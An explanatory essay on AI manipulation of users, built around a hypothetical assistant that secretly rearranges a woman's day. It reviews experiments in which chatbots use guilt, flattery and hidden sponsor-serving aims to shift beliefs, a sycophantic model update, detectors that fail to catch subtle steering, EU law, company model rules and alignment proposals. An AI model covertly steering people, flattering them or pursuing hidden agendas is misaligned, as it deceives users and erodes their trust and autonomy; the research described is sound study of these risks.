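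Steering is easier to justify when the target can undo its effects. A teacher who manipulates a student into taking a useful course wrongs her less if the student can drop it after a week. Mara can cancel the dinner or withdraw her application. In the changed-desire variant, she is just as free to cancel, but the planner has also changed the desire that would have led her to do so.

Almost any excuse for manipulating someone gets weaker when the manipulation is repeated. A friend who pretends to be lonely for a few evenings, so that a woman won't go back to a man who hurts her, can say he had no time to find a better way. If he is still pretending a year later, he has had plenty of time, and he is now controlling her evenings as the other man did.

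## Do AI systems steer their users, and what do the rules forbid?

A friend who has to fake loneliness every evening will probably tire of it, but software can keep up an act indefinitely, with millions of people at once. Most of Mara's arranged day is still imaginary, since no AI system can predict her perfectly or delay a city bus for her. The earlier meeting is more plausible. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that people can already connect AI systems to their personal calendars, and that these systems increasingly act without waiting for a request.

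Suppose Mara lets an assistant manage her calendar. It moves her last meeting earlier because it predicts that she will then walk home. It tells her the new time but not the reason.

### Can software manipulate people, or be kind to them?

Today's assistants mostly run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast numbers of examples. People disagree about whether such programs intend anything. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, a chatbot that listens patiently and reminds her of her worth. Klenk thinks these systems invite people to experience their output as if someone had meant it, even when people know that no one did. He asks how we should judge the systems' influence when no human intention accounts for it.

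Some people think manipulation doesn't require an intention. On this view, if a chatbot makes a user feel guilty about logging off and she stays, it has manipulated her, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. This may seem too broad, since wind that turns a road sign round sends drivers the wrong way without manipulating them. A guilt-inducing reply is less accidental than that. If developers reward a system during training whenever users stay longer, it will tend to repeat whatever makes them stay. The reply then exists because of its effect on people, just as the planner delayed the bus for its effect on Mara. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) therefore asks only whether a system acts as if it were trying, intentionally and covertly, to change someone.

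Others, including people who share Graff's doubts about calling social media algorithms manipulative, would say that software can only have an influence that resembles manipulation. Calling someone a manipulator is usually an accusation, and it makes little sense to accuse a program that can't answer for what it does. The user loses the same amount of time whichever term we use, but the term matters when deciding whom to blame.

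If manipulation is careless influence, as Klenk holds, we can blame the designers. A company is careless if it trains a chatbot to prolong conversations without caring whether its replies give users any reason to stay, even if nobody there thought of using guilt. Good aims don't excuse this, because Klenk thinks that someone promoting healthier habits may still bypass people's reasoning or consent. But a careful company's chatbot could also learn to use guilt. Anyone who still calls that manipulation has to accept that manipulation can happen without anybody being careless.

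It is equally hard to say whether an assistant can be kind. A kind helper acts out of concern for the other person's good. If the assistant has no concern for Mara, an earlier meeting may still benefit her, as a warm radiator does, but only the assistant's designers could be kind. Someone who thinks concern is just a pattern of behaviour might call the assistant kind if it responds to her good and not to something that usually goes with it. We could test this by seeing what the assistant does if Mara sprains her ankle. An assistant that responds to her good would stop moving her meetings, while one that had learned from her satisfaction ratings would stop only if her ratings fell.

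### How persuasive are AI systems?

In experiments, AI systems can now change people's minds better than skilled humans can. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

An AI system can be persuasive without being manipulative, since it may beat a champion debater simply by giving better arguments. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded people mainly by packing their replies with facts, and much less by tailoring them to the individual. If the facts are true and relevant, this is rational persuasion under nearly every definition. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

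Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulative tactics separately from their effects. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the researchers assigned each of them to one of three conditions:

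- **Told to manipulate.** The model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Given only the goal.** The model had a hidden goal and instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. Nobody told it to use the tactics.
- **Cards.** Participants read a set of one-sided information cards and didn't talk to a model.

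In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only the goal. This matters for the question of intent because the second model used some of these tactics without being asked to.

Both versions of the model changed more minds about public policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the investment task, both also made people more willing to stake bonus money on their choice. But with the supplements, the model given only the goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. More manipulative tactics didn't reliably change more minds.

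Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to the model's arguments as well as its tactics. A conversation also differs from a set of cards in many other ways. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use manipulative tactics and can change minds, but not how much the tactics contributed to those changes.

There is much less evidence from real-world use. Criminals use AI to write scams, and political groups use it for propaganda, but there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than manipulation written by people. Propagandists still have to get someone to read their message, and readers hear from other people too. Researchers remove both obstacles when they pay participants to talk to one chatbot about one subject.

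### Steering for the user's good

The best-known case of an AI system changing minds for the better is a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand with 2,190 people, in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories with people who believed them. After three exchanges, belief had fallen by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. The experiment is a poor example of benevolent manipulation because the model changed people's minds by presenting evidence and arguments that they could examine.

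Costello and other colleagues reported in January 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was about as good at increasing belief in them as at reducing it. Someone who is persuaded can't tell from this alone whether the model has corrected or misled her.

Some assistants also steer people's habits. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a study mode, which asks students questions and offers hints instead of giving them the answer. About a week later, ChatGPT began reminding people in long conversations to take a break. Both features influence users for their own good, but a student turns on study mode herself, and the reminder is plainly visible. So they resemble the agreed day and the disclosed day more than the original one.

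### Steering for engagement or approval

Companion apps offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their owners usually profit when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 user farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

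This is manipulation by most of the earlier definitions. The guilt is inappropriate because the user's leaving doesn't ruin the chatbot's evening, and the reply gives her no good reason to stay. But the tactic isn't hidden, and many participants recognised it as manipulative. It also made people more inclined to give up the app, so it may even lose the companies customers.

Flattery is harder to notice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. It endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in early trials,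 although some of OpenAI's own testers thought it felt slightly off.

Apparently, nobody at OpenAI set out to flatter users. The model learned to agree because users rewarded agreement, so the case is a good test of whether manipulation requires intent. People who think it does will say that the model's influence only resembled manipulation. Someone who follows Klenk will ask how carefully OpenAI checked what users were rewarding before it released the update.

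The episode also shows why an assistant that learns from approval may not be good for its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering system became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also trusted the system more and were more eager to use it again. If Mara had asked such an assistant about her friend, it might have told her she was right not to phone, and she would probably have rated it highly.

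### Steering for a hidden sponsor

An assistant may also serve someone the user doesn't know about, as the planner does on the profitable day. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For investing, this was the belief that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial.

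In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, such as selling something, collecting personal data or making the user more dependent. Participants in these conversations had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average across the whole experiment, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so it isn't known how long the changes lasted.

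In other conversations, the model had a hidden aim meant to benefit people and instructions to use manipulative tactics. This is the closest match to Mara's planner in these experiments. Shen and colleagues count it as manipulation and treat its morality as a separate question. They point out that steering someone away from a choice she has thought through might benefit the population but be paternalistic towards her. They also think it matters whether she is vulnerable, whether she can undo the result and how much power the system's owner has over her.

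Software that warns people about such steering would be useful. Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion in text, and almost none of their scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The one exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated only weakly (0.137). Manipulative language often had no measurable effect, and subtle steering could change a belief without setting off a detector. Mara's planner would be even harder to catch this way, since it hardly sends her any messages.

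Telling users what the model is doing seems to work better. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the interface named the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the warnings. One person in an early trial already had "the feeling that it was trying to push me", and found that the labels made this more apparent.

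Disclosure did far more here than in the experiments on nudges, where defaults worked about as well after people learned about them. A likely reason is that these participants found out their adviser was working against them, while an employee who hears that her employer chose a pension default may still trust the employer. Smith and colleagues didn't test a chatbot whose hidden aim was kind, and people might resist one less.

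### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold. In plain terms they are:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
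2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something that she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Her decision causes significant harm to her or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

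The words "or have that effect" matter for software without intentions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final text covers distorted behaviour that leads to significant harm, even if nobody intended the distortion. A company therefore can't defend a harmful chatbot just by showing that the chatbot learned its tactics by accident.

The fourth condition excludes most benevolent manipulation from the Act's ban. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between process harm, which manipulation always causes by subverting a person's reasoning, and outcome harm, which depends on what happens to the person afterwards. Article 5(1)(a) requires serious outcome harm, so it does not support the view that hidden steering wrongs people even when they benefit.

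Two examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* show how much the bans depend on harm. In the first, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. Quitting may make them feel unwell and anxious, but the Commission doesn't consider this significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. In the second, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, a chatbot meant to support people with mental disabilities exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. This falls under a separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which also requires significant harm.

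The first chatbot is a clear case of benevolent manipulation, since a subliminal message can't give a smoker any reason she could consider. The Commission allows it because it helps her. A Kantian would ask whether she had agreed to subliminal treatment. According to *The therapeutic caveat*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, a draft of the law exempted approved therapeutic uses only if people had given specific informed consent. The enacted Act puts its remarks about medical treatment and consent in the preamble, not in the article itself.

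The guidelines also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission does not consider personalised advertising inherently manipulative. The Commission says in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A court could therefore take a stricter view of the chatbot for smokers.

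The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not weaken its ban on manipulation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendment delayed some duties for high-risk systems, added two prohibitions and rolled back nothing that was already in force. A system that breaks none of the Act's bans may still break consumer protection, privacy or other laws.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

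Two leading AI companies have published stricter rules than the EU's, though only for their own models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model Claude. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or pursue hidden agendas. Anthropic considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover.

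The test resembles the proposal that a planner should be able to announce what it is doing, and it doesn't mention harm. The chatbot for smokers would probably fail it, because many people would be upset to learn that someone had sent them subliminal messages, even if they had stopped smoking.

Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing, not just what they want now. This could lead a model to secretly steer people for their own good. The constitution guards against this by treating paternalism as disrespectful and recognising people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

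A narrower rule lets businesses that build products with Claude restrict or adjust what it does, but forbids them from having it manipulate users against the users' interests. Taken alone, that wording would not forbid a business from manipulating people for their benefit, so anyone who objects to such a product has to rely on the constitution's more general rules about honesty.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models, says that an assistant should never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychologically manipulating them or concealing relevant facts. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, and raising OpenAI's revenue isn't one of them. When it carries out tasks for someone, it should stay within the agreed scope and control side effects.

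The Spec warns against flattery and encourages the assistant to support people's ties to the rest of the world. An assistant that followed it might well urge Mara to call her friend, but it would have to do so openly.

These documents describe the companies' aims, and a model may not meet them. OpenAI's published Spec already warned against flattery when the company released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Mara can't sue either company just because its model ignored one of these rules, whereas European authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 5 up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

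### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by governments or companies, which is broader than the EU's ban. He thinks Kantians can accept this right because manipulation insults people's dignity, and people who care only about welfare can accept it because outsiders often choose badly for others.

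Only the Kantian reason clearly applies to a planner that knows Mara perfectly. But even if only her welfare matters, she might want a firm right, because she couldn't distinguish such a planner from one that claims to know her perfectly but is often wrong.

Sunstein is more cautious about making this a legal right. Manipulation is hard to define, so a general ban might be vague and cover too much. The law also doesn't forbid every lie or unkindness. He would start by banning specific practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real agreement, which he compares to theft. An example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel.

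A kind planner takes nothing from Mara in this sense, so she would be among the last people to benefit from such laws. Sunstein's legal proposal has much the same gap as the AI Act, though for a different reason. He limits the law because a good one is hard to write, not because he thinks manipulation is acceptable when it does no harm.

### Mara's calendar under each rule

We can apply these rules to the assistant that moves Mara's meeting so that she will walk home, and compare it with a sponsored version. In the sponsored version, a gym on her route pays the assistant's maker for each new member, and the assistant moves the meeting so that she will pass the gym while it is offering a discount.

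| Rule | Moved so that she walks | Moved for the gym |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed, since it does no significant harm | Probably allowed, unless joining does her serious harm |
| Anthropic's constitution | Contrary to it, because the purpose is hidden | Contrary to it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Depends on what she asked the assistant to do | Contrary to it |
| Sunstein's moral right | Unclear, since she still decides how to get home | Probably infringed |
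| Sunstein's legal proposal | Not a target | A possible target |

Even if the walk did Mara serious harm, the AI Act would forbid it only if the other conditions also held. She can see when her meeting is, what the weather is like and how far it is to her flat, so it is hard to argue that the assistant has impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The gym has a weaker defence, because she doesn't know it paid to bring her past its door. But an unwanted membership is an annoyance for most people and would seldom count as significant harm.

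How the Model Spec applies depends on whose goal the walk serves. If Mara told the assistant that she wanted more exercise, it is pursuing her goal, although it should still tell her about any side effects, such as less time to prepare for the meeting. If she only asked it to keep her appointments from clashing, then exercise was the assistant's idea and it is pursuing its own agenda, even if a kind one.

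Anthropic's test depends partly on Mara's reaction. Suppose she would laugh, not be upset, if she found out about the walk. The assistant could then comfortably tell her, so the warning sign is absent. But it would also have little reason to keep quiet, and the constitution still rules out hidden agendas.

The assistant could satisfy all of these rules by sending Mara a short message asking whether it may move her meeting to three o'clock so that she can walk home in daylight. It would lose very little by asking, because the walk doesn't depend on surprise. But a chance meeting with her friend does depend on surprise, and Mara might say no if the assistant asked about it first.

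## Can an AI system foresee a person's choices without steering them?

An assistant that asks Mara whether it may move her meeting still has to choose when to ask and how to word the question. If it is capable enough, it will predict that she is more likely to say yes after lunch, or when the message mentions daylight. As with Petrov's breakfast, its designers can't keep it from influencing her, because even staying silent has an effect it can predict.

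Designers could try to keep the system ignorant of how its actions influence people's decisions, but Armstrong calls this foolish in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. He and Gorman instead propose indifference, which would let the system know about its influence but forbid it to give that influence any weight when choosing what to do. Their post leaves open what exactly giving it no weight means.

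### Two schedules for Mara

Suppose an assistant can plan Mara's Wednesday in two ways, and applying for the job is worth 10 units of well-being to her. Schedule A provides comfort worth 2 units and leaves a 30% chance that she applies. Schedule B provides comfort worth only 1 unit, but it includes a quiet half-hour that raises the chance to 80%.

An ordinary maximiser adds the comfort to the expected value of her applying. An indifferent system makes the same calculation but uses a fixed chance that she applies, say 50%, for both schedules.

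| Schedule | Comfort | Real chance that she applies | Ordinary score | Score with the chance fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30% | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| B | 1 | 80% | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The ordinary maximiser picks B and the indifferent system picks A. The 50% is a fixed value rather than a forecast, and any other figure would lead to the same choice because it would add the same amount to both scores. The figure would matter if the assistant could also do something whose value depends on whether she applies. Suppose it could book a practice interview that reduces her comfort by 1 unit and benefits her by 4 units if she applies. It would book the interview with the chance fixed at 50%, but not at 10%.

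The indifferent system still influences Mara. She is much less likely to apply than under schedule B, and the system had predicted this when it chose. Its choice also lowers her expected benefit from 9 units to 5. A social media company that stops steering its users may lose money itself, but here Mara bears the loss. A person therefore loses the most from indifference when the steering would have been kind.

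One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a butler could take its influence on Petrov into account if it also told him what it knew about breakfast, so that he could resist an effect he didn't endorse. Similarly, the assistant could show Mara both schedules with its forecasts. If she chose B, she would get the larger benefit without secrecy. The reader conceded that a far more intelligent system could explain only so much to a person. Disclosure is also hard to combine with indifference, because a system that gives no weight to whether Mara applies has little reason to tell her that her schedule affects whether she does.

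### Cutting one causal route

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train AI systems based on indifference. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down a goal for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. One example is a person's political beliefs, which designers may think it unethical to rank or may not trust themselves to rank well. Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the system's incentive to control such beliefs than specify which ones it should promote.

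Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from the system's action to the things it affects, and from those things to the system's reward. If a chain of arrows runs from the action through a user's beliefs to the reward, the system can gain by controlling those beliefs, which they call an instrumental control incentive. A path-specific objective excludes effects on the reward that pass through that chain.

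An ordinary system chooses an action *a* to maximise the expected value of the reward *U(a, Z after a)*, where *Z* is the delicate thing. The modified system chooses *a* to maximise the expected value of *U(a, Z after d)*, where *d* is a default action. In the example of the two schedules, *Z* is whether Mara applies, and the fixed 50% represents what she would do under the default.

Designers can set the default by simulating what would happen under some trustworthy policy, estimating how the delicate thing usually changes, or freezing it in its present state. The default must not depend on the action the system is evaluating, since otherwise the incentive would return.

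Farquhar and colleagues first tried this in a toy world where a system has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the system can push him into the river. An ordinary system pushes him and collects the 10 points. The modified system values the short path at zero, as if he were still standing there, and goes the long way. When the researchers gave the system a 10% chance of moving at random, it sometimes pushed him in by accident and then took the short path, since the way was clear. The modification had removed the incentive to push him but had not given the system any reason to avoid doing so.

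This result fits the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024), under which a system intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. By this definition, the assistant that picks schedule A foresees that Mara probably won't apply but doesn't intend that outcome.

A second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles, assuming that people grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But tastes still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the articles were chosen at random.

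For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But if the articles that most interest someone also radicalise her, a system could radicalise her just by choosing articles that interest her. Nobody has a general way to prove that something is stable, and Mara's quarrel with her friend clearly isn't, since nine minutes at a bus stop can end it.

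### How the incentive can return

Removing a route from a diagram doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as if the route were gone. Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* discusses an earlier design that chooses posts according to what a user would have clicked on if her opinions hadn't changed. They test the idea on a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent carrying an expensive weapon. She loses, blames her cheap weapon and buys the expensive one.

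Suppose the designers tell the system to predict her spending as if she still thought both weapons equally good. If both are swords, this works, because the system predicts that she will buy the cheaper one and so gains nothing by making her admire the other. But if the expensive weapon is a mace, watching her opponent also teaches her how to fight with one. Every player who has learned this has also come to overrate maces, so the system has no data on players who have the skill but don't overrate maces. It may conclude that the skill makes people buy maces. Since the designers didn't tell it to ignore skill, it would then keep pushing maces.

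One of the original designers replied that they had never claimed the design would prevent influence, which could remain as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because a system could learn to act exactly as if it were trying to manipulate the person.

Another reply to Armstrong and Gorman shows what the design can still achieve. A website suggests five posts in a row, and a reader leaves as soon as she declines one. She has a 50% chance of clicking on any post about cats. She has only a 40% chance of clicking on a first post about pandas, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the others. Five cat posts bring in about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring in 2, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system that ignores the change in her taste predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

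The same reply mentions two limits. If every available post changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whichever posts the system chooses. The system also needs to know accurately what each reader thought beforehand, and designers would struggle to infer this from past clicks.

Ignoring a real effect can also make a system plan badly. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) describes a similar objective. One reader of Taylor's post imagined an antagonist who always responds so that the system's real score is 0. Because the system ignores this response, it calculates that choosing at random will earn 0.5 on average. Likewise, an assistant that ignored its effect on Mara's mood could annoy her while still planning as if she were cheerful.

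### Whatever she had wanted

We could look at what a system does to people instead of changing its goal. A reader of Armstrong's Petrov post proposed a test. If you ask an AI to help you choose shoes, and you would have ended up with blue ones no matter which shoes you liked beforehand, the AI is probably manipulating you. An AI that doesn't manipulate you would give you knowledge and let your choice depend on your preferences.

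This gives a plausible result for the changed desire, because the planner would presumably have kept playing the songs no matter how little Mara had wanted her friend back at the start.

The test also flags some innocent people. Another reader pointed out that if a shop assistant truthfully says that only blue shoes are in stock, every customer who buys shoes will leave with blue ones. Likewise, a good arithmetic teacher brings all her pupils to the same answer, whatever they believed before.

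The test also misses some manipulators. On the original day, the planner delays the bus because a reunion would be good for Mara. If she had wanted to avoid her friend for good reasons, it would have arranged something else. The result therefore depends on what she wants, so the planner passes even though it has hidden everything from her. A benevolent planner that adapts to its target's preferences will generally do well on this test, so someone who objects to its secrecy needs a different test.

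A third reader worried about who would apply the test. To use it, Mara has to imagine what she would have done with other preferences, and a capable manipulator could interfere with her ability to do this. The proposer replied that the test was only the best way they had found to think about manipulation, not a definition that could withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes.

### When the system can change what she wants

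The shoe test compares different preferences that a person might have started with. Sometimes the system itself changes her preferences, and then designers must decide which preferences it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she asks for fast food. If designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

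In the usual mathematical model, a system maximises the sum of the rewards it receives at each step, and the function *R* that sets those rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a subscript *θ* to *R*, which stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ*, so the same event can be good according to one *θ* and bad according to another. Its designers therefore have to choose which *θ* determines the rewards it maximises.

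Scoring each moment by how the person judges it at the time is the obvious approach, but it can reward an AI for changing the person's views. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so this scoring rewards converting him. Systems that choose content to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

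Another answer is to count only the preferences a person starts with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. A system that serves his original preference makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is. So a system that counts only a person's original preferences may still have to change his preferences to give him what he first wanted.

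Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction as the person judges it at each moment | Often rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as she judges it at the end | Gives the system a free hand to influence her, since her earlier views count for nothing |
| Satisfaction by her original preferences | Can lock her into them, change them anyway or make her miserable |
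| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have developed without the system | Can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her badly |
| Satisfaction at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Rules out influence, but may leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
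| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still change her |
| Results that every possible version of her likes at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. It lets a system influence someone only if, under every *θ* she could come to have, she would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one version of her without making it worse for another. In the changed-desire variant, the Mara who doesn't want her friend back would veto the songs. But every version of Mara that the system could bring about gets a veto. The more ways a system can change her, the more vetoes there are, so a very powerful planner could hardly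 do anything for her.

Carroll and colleagues also found that the influence in Bob's example could seem welcome if they kept the numbers and changed only the story. If so, designers can't use the mathematics to distinguish indoctrination from education. The problem remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

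Their model has no direct way to represent what a person thinks about being influenced, which is important in Mara's case. She might want her friend back both before and after the delay and still object to someone arranging it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a model would need to let people judge changes in their preferences as well as what happens to them.

Later work pays more attention to how preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences shift while an AI system is learning from them. It argues that the system should follow legitimate changes but might ignore illegitimate ones, and that designers must understand what caused a change to tell the difference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers measure and limit how AI systems shape people's preferences, as well as check whether the systems satisfy them. A survey,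 *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge a system by how satisfied people are over a whole course of events. This would catch a system that pleases Alice today but leaves her less satisfied next year. Designers would still have to decide whether to judge her satisfaction by her present preferences or her later ones.

### Would a very capable system have any use for the word?

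These proposals all assume that designers can eventually say which influences are acceptable. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, doubts this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. He guesses that no definition of "manipulation" or "empowerment" is robust enough to constrain a system much more capable than we are.

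He begins with how people ordinarily use the words. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed presses it for his own reasons, we trace it back to Ahmed and stop there, as if nothing had caused his will. But Ahmed's deepest desires also have causes, such as his biology and circumstances. The better a system understands these causes, the less sense it makes for the system to end its explanation at Ahmed's will.

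People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes notes that a famous self-help book promises to teach readers to *influence* people rather than manipulate them. He fears that an AI with a strong goal and a dislike of manipulation could slowly change what people want, and what they consider acceptable, while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

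Byrnes sees much merit in indifference but rejects it too. Above all, he wants advanced AI to discover surprising truths and explain them to us. He doubts that a system can explain something difficult without caring whether its listener understands it. Since what people believe affects what they want, a system that cares about their beliefs can't be wholly indifferent to their desires.

This shows that complete indifference is too much to ask, but a narrower kind may be possible. A teacher can try hard to make her class understand a proposed tax without minding how anyone votes. She knows some explanations will win more votes for it, but she can still choose the clearest one. An assistant could likewise make sure Mara understood the job without giving weight to whether she applied. It would be harder to check that a system was doing this, since a biased explanation can look like a clear one.

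Several replies to Byrnes's post try to rescue the concept:

- **Deception without free will.** One commenter describes an AI that tells someone falsehoods or half-truths, predicts the mistaken beliefs that result, and gets her to act in a way that serves its own preferences. Nothing in this description requires an uncaused will. It covers the false message about the bus, at least if we count the planner's kind aim as its own preference, but not the original day.
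- **Cooperation inside a mind.** John Wentworth suggests that any general intelligence solves big problems by splitting them into smaller ones. The parts working on the smaller problems mustn't manipulate each other, or the whole would fall apart. So there may be a natural notion of non-manipulation for an AI to discover. Byrnes answers that human minds aren't made of separate parts in this way, and that people keep the larger goal in view while they work on a smaller one.
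- **Legitimate change.** Abram Demski would replace "manipulation" with the question of whether a person regards a change in her opinions as legitimate. Many people refuse heroin although they know that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the process that would change their minds. Byrnes finds this word more helpful, but still not precise enough to build on.
- **A vote of future selves.** Another commenter outlines an idea from the research group ARC Theory, with some uncertainty about the details. An AI would take an action only if the person's possible future selves approved of it overall, including the selves who would exist if it had acted differently.

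The last of these stops the planner from winning approval merely by creating someone who approves, which relying on Mara's gratitude couldn't do. The Mara who has heard the songs is glad of them, but the view of the Mara who never heard them also counts. Designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each version of her and which versions to exclude as corrupted.

Other commenters think people could make the judgement themselves by telling the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. One describes an AI that likes pink ponies and admits that it will keep describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful. Its user can then allow or forbid this. A critic replies that an AI with such a goal would have a reason to steer its user away from asking about manipulation, using methods she wouldn't recognise as manipulative.

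Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical kind of AI and declines to comment on today's language models. A rule can also be useful without a perfect definition. For example, courts enforce bans on "undue influence" over people making wills, though lawyers disagree about borderline cases. Byrnes's argument is most worrying for a system that can predict the judges as well as it predicts Mara.

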